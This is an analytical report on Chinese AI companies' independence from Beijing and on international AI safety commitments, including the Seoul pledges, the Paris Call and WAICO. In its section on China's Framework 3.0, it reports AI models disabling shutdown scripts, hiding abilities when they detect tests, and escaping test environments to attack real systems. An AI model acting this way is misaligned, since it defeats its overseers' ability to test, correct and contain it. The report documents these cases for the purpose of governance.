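Amodei's plans for pacing would eventually need the cooperation of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Much like their American competitors, these companies set their own prices, compete for engineers and decide which models to build. They have less freedom when they deal with foreign companies and governments. A company speaks for itself in those dealings if it can choose whom to meet, take a position that its government dislikes, and keep a promise without first asking an official.

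### Registration, party committees and state money

Developers generally have to register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service. These powers do not determine what an executive says abroad, but a company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason not to embarrass it. Internetua, a Ukrainian technology site, relays a September report that the regulator was also examining whether two leading developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude.

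The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires the employer to support its activities. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have party committees. Party committees take part in major decisions at state-owned companies but have no formal vote at private ones, where outsiders seldom learn how much influence they have.

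State investment varies widely between companies. Several city governments have put money into Zhipu, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Some state stakes are small but carry unusual rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

Chinese executives also remember what happened to Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the finance company he controlled, and he stayed out of public view for months. Regulators had genuine worries about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause, but few executives would want to take the same risk.

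### The Manus decision

Manus, a start-up whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports, is the clearest case of state control over a foreign deal. Its founders started the company in China, then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an investment led by the American firm Benchmark. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion.

Beijing opened an inquiry into Meta's purchase of Manus in January. In March it barred two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Liu (2026) reported for CNN in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* that Meta had already built Manus into its internal systems by then. Meta said the purchase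 had complied fully with the law.

The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a Financial Times report in which someone briefed on the order said that a finished deal was hard to undo, and that Beijing mainly wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before Trump's visit. But the order also affected Manus itself, which told its users in August that it was returning to independent operations and would delete some of their data, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

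Manus remained within Beijing's reach despite having a Singapore address, an American investor and an American buyer. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that the authorities based their claim on where engineers had created the technology. It also quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, whose lesson for founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Beijing's power over the two founders may have mattered as much as the legal argument.

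### Permission to travel

Unofficial dialogue depends on who is allowed to travel. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says officials were worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg article from May 2026, reports a stricter policy under which some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose these specialists for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer.

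AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they are deemed to endanger China's industrial or technological security. According to a further Bloomberg report from late September, summarised by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for a short holiday, although the sources said this was not a blanket ban. The rules are public, but Bloomberg's reporting on particular companies and families relies on anonymous sources.

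Organizers who invite a DeepSeek engineer to Singapore may therefore also be asking a ministry to allow the trip. If the engineer comes, the organizers can assume that officials did not object, but not that officials wrote the engineer's remarks.

Executives outside AI similarly depend on governments, including foreign ones. Before the September summit, two sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had suggested bringing Chinese business leaders and Beijing had agreed in principle. Chinese officials told several companies to keep executives ready to travel, and BYD, the battery maker CATL and Xiaomi were expected to take part. According to The Korea Times' *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026), the governments never settled the details, the American invitations did not arrive, and the executives who had flown to Washington spent the evening of the state dinner elsewhere.

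### The refused meetings of July 2026

In July 2026 a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the commission's first such trip in seven years. The members met officials, scholars, diplomats and business representatives. But Mike Kuiken, the vice-chairman, said they had failed to secure many meetings, "including with some of China's leading technology companies", and called that a data point in itself (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Kuiken named no company, but World Journal's *美國會鷹派代表團隔7年訪中吃閉門羹 科技巨頭集體拒見* lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that declined.

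Observers explained this by both the companies' interests and Beijing's. Guancha's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026) relays comments from Denis Simon, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology, and David Zhang of Trivium China. Zhang said that anything an executive told the commission could appear in its annual report as grounds for new restrictions. Simon stressed that Beijing sees the commission as a player in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, so candid talks would carry risk for little strategic gain. Razdan likewise cites analysts who saw Beijing taking a more selective approach to AI diplomacy.

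The companies had enough reason to refuse to meet the commission even without an order from Beijing. The commission had urged tighter export controls in 2025, it has no power to relax any, and its members arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported an instruction from Beijing. But Chinese officials and think-tank experts did meet the delegation, which would also fit a decision by Beijing to let only certain people talk to it. Even if DeepSeek were completely independent, it would probably have turned the commission down, so the episode is poor evidence for or against the companies' independence.

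Twenty-two Chinese companies still toured the United States that month to meet possible partners such as Cargill and Visa, according to Global Times' *Chinese business delegation visits US after bilateral trade video call*. A state-backed trade council led the trip, and the article names none of the leading model developers.

### Edits sent through Nvidia

A better test of independence became public in December. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for chip sales to China in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and they sent back edits. At the request of the department's Jeffrey Kessler, Teter then joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech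 giants gave US government feedback* bases this account on the committee's summary and notes that it is unclear whether the edits changed anything.

Chinese companies had tried to influence an American trade rule through an American supplier. That is private diplomacy, even if they never spoke to an official themselves. It is not known whether Beijing was aware of the edits. The companies clearly wanted the chips they had ordered, but their government only partly shared that interest and later kept most of the chips out of the mainland.

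### Safety promises and tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, explain what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks. The promises overlap with those made in Seoul that May by a mostly Western group of companies that also included Zhipu.

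Ministries oversaw the alliance's founding, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs its daily work. AI Safety in China describes CAICT as central to national standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. CAICT has also published the results of its own security tests on coding models. Companies that signed were therefore partly agreeing with a body close to their regulator, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of what they independently believe. But they may be more likely to keep the commitments, since the ministry can notice who ignores them.

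The commitments set no penalty for breaking them and no level of danger at which a company must stop. There is little outside evidence on whether companies comply. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded seven developers on safety and gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. But it used its own criteria, not the alliance's commitments, and it warned that its criteria rewarded voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China, where regulation already covers some of the same ground.

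DeepSeek published its own safety tests of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. In those tests, R1 was about as safe as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It did better with a separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the paper that users could trick R1 into giving harmful answers. This helps to explain why a DeepSeek model did so badly when CAISI tested it against known evasion techniques.

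Anthropic and OpenAI also publish frameworks that link dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the best-known Chinese equivalent in July 2025, but neither can commit Alibaba or Moonshot to following it.

### What company leaders say about risk

Two leaders of Zhipu signed statements at the scientists' dialogues in 2024. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was more worried about jobs than about runaway AI. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and that companies should warn the public which jobs would disappear first. The Chinese authorities hosted the conference, so concern about AI's effects is evidently an acceptable subject.

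In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's final goal and described a stage in which AI would improve itself. That ambition is hard to reconcile with pacing, since self-improvement is what Amodei wants to limit.

Most public Chinese comment on extreme risk comes from outside the AI companies. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, collects Chinese statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. It quotes political leaders, diplomats and academics, but no company executive. When American executives backed pacing in September, the Chinese companies their plan would slow down were best placed to answer, but a prominent reply came from China Daily. The newspaper compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules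 before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

### Who rejected a slowdown in December

Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published in early December, summarises a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong. Three universities, one each from Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore, organised the forum, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Kanchwala's headline refers to "leaders", but none of the speakers named in the reports works for an AI company or is a government minister or spokesman.

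| Speaker | Post | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen; member of a national advisory committee on AI | "Development is paramount"; restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals |
| Gong Ke | Executive director of an institute for AI development strategy | Evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests; incident reports should be mandatory |
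| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua University; moderator | Warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits |

All three are academics who advise the state or lead institutes that do. Their views are a fair guide to what the policy community considers reasonable, but they are not government decisions or evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot would respond to a proposal.

The rejection was also narrower than the headline suggested. Gao opposed slowing AI in general but would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, a danger close to the one Amodei's speed limit is meant to address. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident so that their notification mechanism could work. An American negotiator would find more common ground in these remarks than in the replies from Chinese state media.

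### What Framework 3.0 asks of developers

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, is the most detailed Chinese account of what developers should do. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that humans could become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems.

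Under supply-chain security, it also lists the risk that export controls by "certain countries" could cut developers off from chips and software. This entry would look odd in an American document. A Chinese negotiator can cite it to bring chip controls into any conversation about AI safety.

The framework asks developers to check a model's safety during training as well as before release, and to build safety into each stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of a research institute under the internet regulator, as saying that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, an appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also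 calls for a person to approve high-risk actions and for the operator to cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it.

All of this is advice, because TC260 writes technical standards and the framework is neither a mandatory standard nor a regulation. No official can fine a company simply for ignoring it. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described its contents as recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But this type of advice can later become binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) thought the previous version might preview later standards and perhaps regulations.

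They also found Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors. A Chinese company can probably influence policy more effectively by helping to draft such texts than by publishing an essay. Foreigners can see the contributors' names, but not which clauses a company fought for or removed.

Chinese officials are developing binding rules alongside the framework. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a policy issued in May by three government bodies requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave, and that officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported in July that a state-led safety benchmark for models was also under way. A comprehensive AI law is still in preparation.

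Zhao points to two gaps in the existing rules. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory while it trains a model, and the rules do not provide for this. The rules also apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights may fall outside them. Chinese developers affect the rest of the world most by releasing weights, and the written rules leave them freer to make that decision than most others.

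### American companies also answer to a government

The US government uses some of the same powers. In 2019 a government committee that reviews foreign investment made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, years after buying it. Nvidia needs licences to sell to China, and its board reinstated Jensen Huang after the president called for his return. American laboratories that want to coordinate a slowdown may need an exemption from competition law. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of requests for such exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

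At the end of September OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns, and Trump called the heads of the AI laboratories to the White House. He and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed an oversight document. The companies agreed to set up independent safety committees, admit outside auditors and monitor their models during training, according to *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Like Framework 3.0, the document combines internal and outside checks, and it could later become law.

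The two systems differ most in what happens after open disagreement. Amodei kept arguing for pacing after Trump dismissed it, and Anthropic opposed chip sales that the administration had approved. No head of a leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly campaigned for a policy that Beijing had just rejected. When a Chinese company reaches an agreement with foreigners, officials have probably raised no objection, which makes the agreement more likely to last. A Chinese company's silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether its executives disagree with Beijing or have nothing to add.

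## Company signatures on international AI commitments

Zhipu has signed the same international safety pledge as OpenAI and Anthropic, and two other Chinese developers later joined it. There has been little evidence since 2024 that a pledge signed by both American and Chinese companies binds them more than a one-sided pledge would, partly because the strongest Chinese developers never signed. In theory it should, because each signatory has less reason to fear that restraint will lose it business to a foreign rival.

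### What a signature commits a company to

When a company signs an international AI commitment, it announces how it intends to behave, usually at a summit that governments host. The other signatories give it nothing in exchange, so they would struggle to sue it for breaking the commitment. No court or inspector oversees compliance.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach |
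|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States | The other parties, sometimes through a tribunal | Claims for reparation, countermeasures, suspension of the treaty |
| Contract | The parties | The injured party, in court or arbitration | Damages, or an order to perform |
| National law | Everyone within its scope | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private plaintiffs | Fines, orders, loss of a licence |
| Company pledge | The signatory, by its own word | Nobody directly; governments, customers, staff and critics can apply pressure | Mainly bad publicity |

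A pledge can still acquire legal force if a consumer regulator treats a broken public promise as deceptive, or if a legislature requires companies to follow the policies they publish. Otherwise, enforcement depends on somebody noticing that a company has broken its pledge. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 commentary, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the companies' existing safety policies said or whether the companies followed them. Several organisations have since started checking.

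### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Alibaba and Tencent attended, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious harm. The signatories were 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union.

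Attending the summit did not commit the companies to anything. The closest it came to a company commitment was on the second day, when a smaller group of governments and developers supported, in a statement, government testing of new models before and after release. The group did not include the Chinese government or any Chinese company.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies made their own promises at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each signatory promised to take four steps with its frontier models:

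1. Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. In the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can do so.

They also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders could then check whether the companies had met the deadline and what they had published.

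The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model without either breaking the pledge. They may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why. They agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their "home governments", information that is too sensitive to publish. The text defines a company's home government by the location of its headquarters, so Zhipu would report to the Chinese government and OpenAI to the US government, with neither company entitled to know what the other had found.

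Sixteen companies signed the agreement on the first day, including one Chinese company, Zhipu. The UK government called the agreement a world first and drew attention to the signatories from China and the Middle East. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later, as did Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, bringing the total to 20. Alibaba, which had attended the Bletchley summit, did not sign, and neither did DeepSeek.

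Zhipu promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds, but the Chinese government did not join a ministerial statement there in which 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared ones, notes Freshfields, a law firm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says that China also did not sign the governments' declaration in Seoul, although it signed the one at the Paris summit the following February, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

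The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese industry alliance's commitments closely followed the Seoul wording. It hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul text itself and help companies converge on good practice.

### Who published a framework

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The following count groups them by headquarters.

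| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** |

IBM and Samsung are among the eight companies that had not published a frontier safety framework, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports the same totals and points out that companies outside China had also failed to publish one. Mistral, the leading French developer, had published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Zhipu and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

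The deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year they were due. But European and American lawmakers were writing rules about such frameworks at the same time, which gave the Western companies another reason to publish.

Zhipu had less to gain from publishing. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, a month before the deadline, which is unlikely to have increased its interest in a Western summit process. The Future of Life Institute says Zhipu's safety strategy relies on government guidance.

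Zhipu's conduct has been somewhat better than its paperwork suggests. In November 2026 three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts open-weight models into three zones. Developers would release green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open models should face lower danger thresholds than closed ones, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

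The paper cites Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised, though the account comes partly from Zhipu's employees. The paper also gives recommendations to developers in general, so it is not quite the company framework that Zhipu promised.

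### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

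The scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. But the weaknesses make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its promises. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, left unclear who would decide, and defined unacceptable risk in words such as "severe". Several measured risk relative to what competitors had already released.

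In an earlier American pledge, 16 companies, none of them Chinese, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public behaviour at 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The two reviews used different criteria, so the 53% does not show that companies kept this pledge better than the one with Chinese signatories. The figures also provide no evidence that adding Chinese signatories improved compliance.

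The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades allow a rough comparison between Chinese companies that signed at Seoul and those that did not. Zhipu signed and scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, while Alibaba did not sign and scored 0.87. The index counts the Seoul signature among its indicators, which if anything raised Zhipu's score. DeepSeek, which also did not sign, scored 0.47, but the French company Mistral signed and came last with 0.33. These are too few companies to prove much, but a signature appears to be a poor guide to how a company manages risk.

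### Promises that depend on competitors

The most serious retreat has come from companies that did publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached their red lines. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Companies may revise their approach under the Seoul text, but this condition is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable, because a model is no safer when a rival has released a similar one.

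Pledges by both sides ought to help in this situation. If Anthropic fears losing ground to DeepSeek, a matching promise from DeepSeek should make it easier for Anthropic to keep its own. The Seoul commitments could not work this way because DeepSeek had promised nothing, and Zhipu had promised thresholds that it never published. American companies could not tell whether a Chinese signatory was holding back. American companies also compete with one another, and all of the leading American developers had signed.

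A two-sided pledge could still bind companies more than a one-sided one, but the Seoul experience suggests that a second side's signature adds little unless the signatory is a serious competitor and others can check its conduct. The companies now take a similar position. According to the Future of Life Institute, those that endorsed the option of a pause in 2026 would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. They did not define what would start or end the pause.

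National law has done more to give the frameworks force than companies' signatures on foreign commitments. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. It is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have taken no public position.

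These laws make part of a voluntary promise legally binding and let a regulator act on a breach. However, a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security after a video meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. Governments and companies, which had signed separate documents at the Seoul summit, both signed the Paris Call, though this does not make it a treaty.

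Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The six countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The ten companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, also signed.

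No Chinese company or government is on the list. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon are also missing, although all four signed at Seoul. US Treasury Secretary Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, Arab48 reported, but none of the three countries signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

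The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to hold developers and operators accountable, and to improve early warning of serious incidents. Developers are to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, support independent evaluation, and build ways to shut a model down. Evaluators' findings would go into a public directory, except for sensitive ones.

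The Paris Call's plan for a common framework goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let each company devise its own. In other respects the Call is weaker. It sets no deadline, while the Seoul commitments gave companies nine months to publish their frameworks. It also sets no common limit on risk, and the French presidency's announcement mentioned no penalties. These gaps matter because signatories may not follow through. As of June, Mistral, which signed the Call, had not published the framework it had promised in Seoul two years earlier.

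It is too early to say how well the signatories will comply. Even if they comply fully, the arrangement for sharing warnings will not give them warnings from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Call remains open to new signatories, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 may be a better way to engage Beijing, since China is a member.

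### Organisations that belong to states

China has put more effort into a body of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

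The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, Arab48 reported. The United States is not a member. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. It also quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres as telling the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

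Companies are not founding members of WAICO, and the published descriptions of the agreement give them no other formal role. Their support is still useful to Beijing, as Vice Premier Ding showed in October when he welcomed it from the American-chaired board at Tsinghua. If WAICO later adopts rules, China could apply them to Alibaba or DeepSeek through its own regulators even if the companies had signed nothing, but it would have no such power over OpenAI. The agreement's stated aims are very general, and it has so far produced no rules for developers.

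Companies have a larger role in UN discussions of AI, but they cannot vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which companies can take part alongside governments. The Security Council invited Altman and Amodei to speak in September 2026, but only its member states could have adopted a resolution. The global body that OpenAI proposed in May, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also belong to governments.

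The UN panel can at least address companies on both sides at once. According to Tse and colleagues, the panel argued in its preliminary report that shared, standardised risk thresholds were urgently needed. A group of governments that did not include China's had set itself much the same task at the Seoul summit two years earlier.

### Standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum

Chinese and American companies work together on technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run the main international committee on AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, with one vote each. Engineers from companies attend as part of their national delegations, so an Alibaba expert and a Microsoft expert can draft the same clause while representing different countries. Companies can join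 the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union directly, but only governments vote at its assemblies.

A standard is voluntary at first, like a summit pledge, but gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator refers to it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against it and withdraw the certificate if the company falls short. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent check on their signatories. But the standard covers management processes, such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, and doesn't set a capability level at which a developer must stop. Companies on both sides can agree to it partly because it does so little to limit the race between them.

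Chinese companies also contribute to safety texts in forums that China organises. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a World Internet Conference report, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The Cloud Security Alliance, a US-based industry body, also took part, and one of the report's two leaders works at Cambridge. Contributing to such a report does not commit a company to follow it.

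Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. No Chinese developer is known to have joined.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum said in February 2026 that members had successfully shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

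The arrangement without Chinese members seems to have produced more exchange than the pledge signed by both Chinese and Western companies. It has few members, most of them operate under the same laws, and each gets something back for what it contributes. A Chinese member would also complicate the second category because of the dispute over distillation, since DeepSeek could hardly receive the same warnings about false accounts as Anthropic and OpenAI.

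## Why companies engage, and when talk can change behaviour

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings because each gets warnings back. A company has less obvious reasons to send researchers to meet Chinese academics, or to ask governments for rules that would slow its own work. At least six motives could explain this, and a company may have several at once. Different motives would lead to somewhat different behaviour, so the public record can narrow them down.

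| Motive | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of accidents | Costly precautions even when rivals take none | Dropping a precaution because rivals lack it |
| Sales | Good relations with officials who control a market, and silence about AI risk | Turning customers away |
| Relief from competitive pressure | Offers to slow down if rivals do the same | Slowing down alone |
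| Influence over future rules | Detailed proposals and a presence wherever officials draft rules | Backing rules that suit the company badly |
| Reputation with staff and the public | Publicity, often after a resignation or scandal | Keeping creditable conduct secret |
| Information about rivals | Sending technical staff to closed meetings, with many questions | Sending only lobbyists |

### What the companies' conduct suggests

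The pursuit of sales explains Nvidia's dealings with Beijing much better than it explains Anthropic's. In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. In 2026 it fell out with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a threat to the supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That is his own account, but ending those sales and falling out with the Pentagon evidently lost the company customers.

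Concern for reputation can't explain the Geneva talks of 2023, since the companies kept quiet about them and declined to comment when the press found out. It fits the events of September 2026 better. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within a decade above 10%. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. But METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August, so fear of accidents explains the essay's timing about as well. The two motives are also hard to separate at a company whose researchers are frightened,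 because it has to take accidents seriously to keep those researchers.

Amodei uses reputation deliberately. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

The questions OpenAI staff asked Concordia AI in October look like an attempt to learn about rivals. But Concordia does not build frontier models, so it could tell them more about Chinese intentions than about Chinese technology, and someone who feared a race would also want to know those intentions.

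The desire to influence rules explains Amodei's engagement better than Altman's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed on a regulatory framework that included outside testing before release. Yet on 15 September Altman argued at a conference in San Francisco that companies would pace their technology safely without regulation. Eight days later he told the Security Council that governments should shape the most important decisions.

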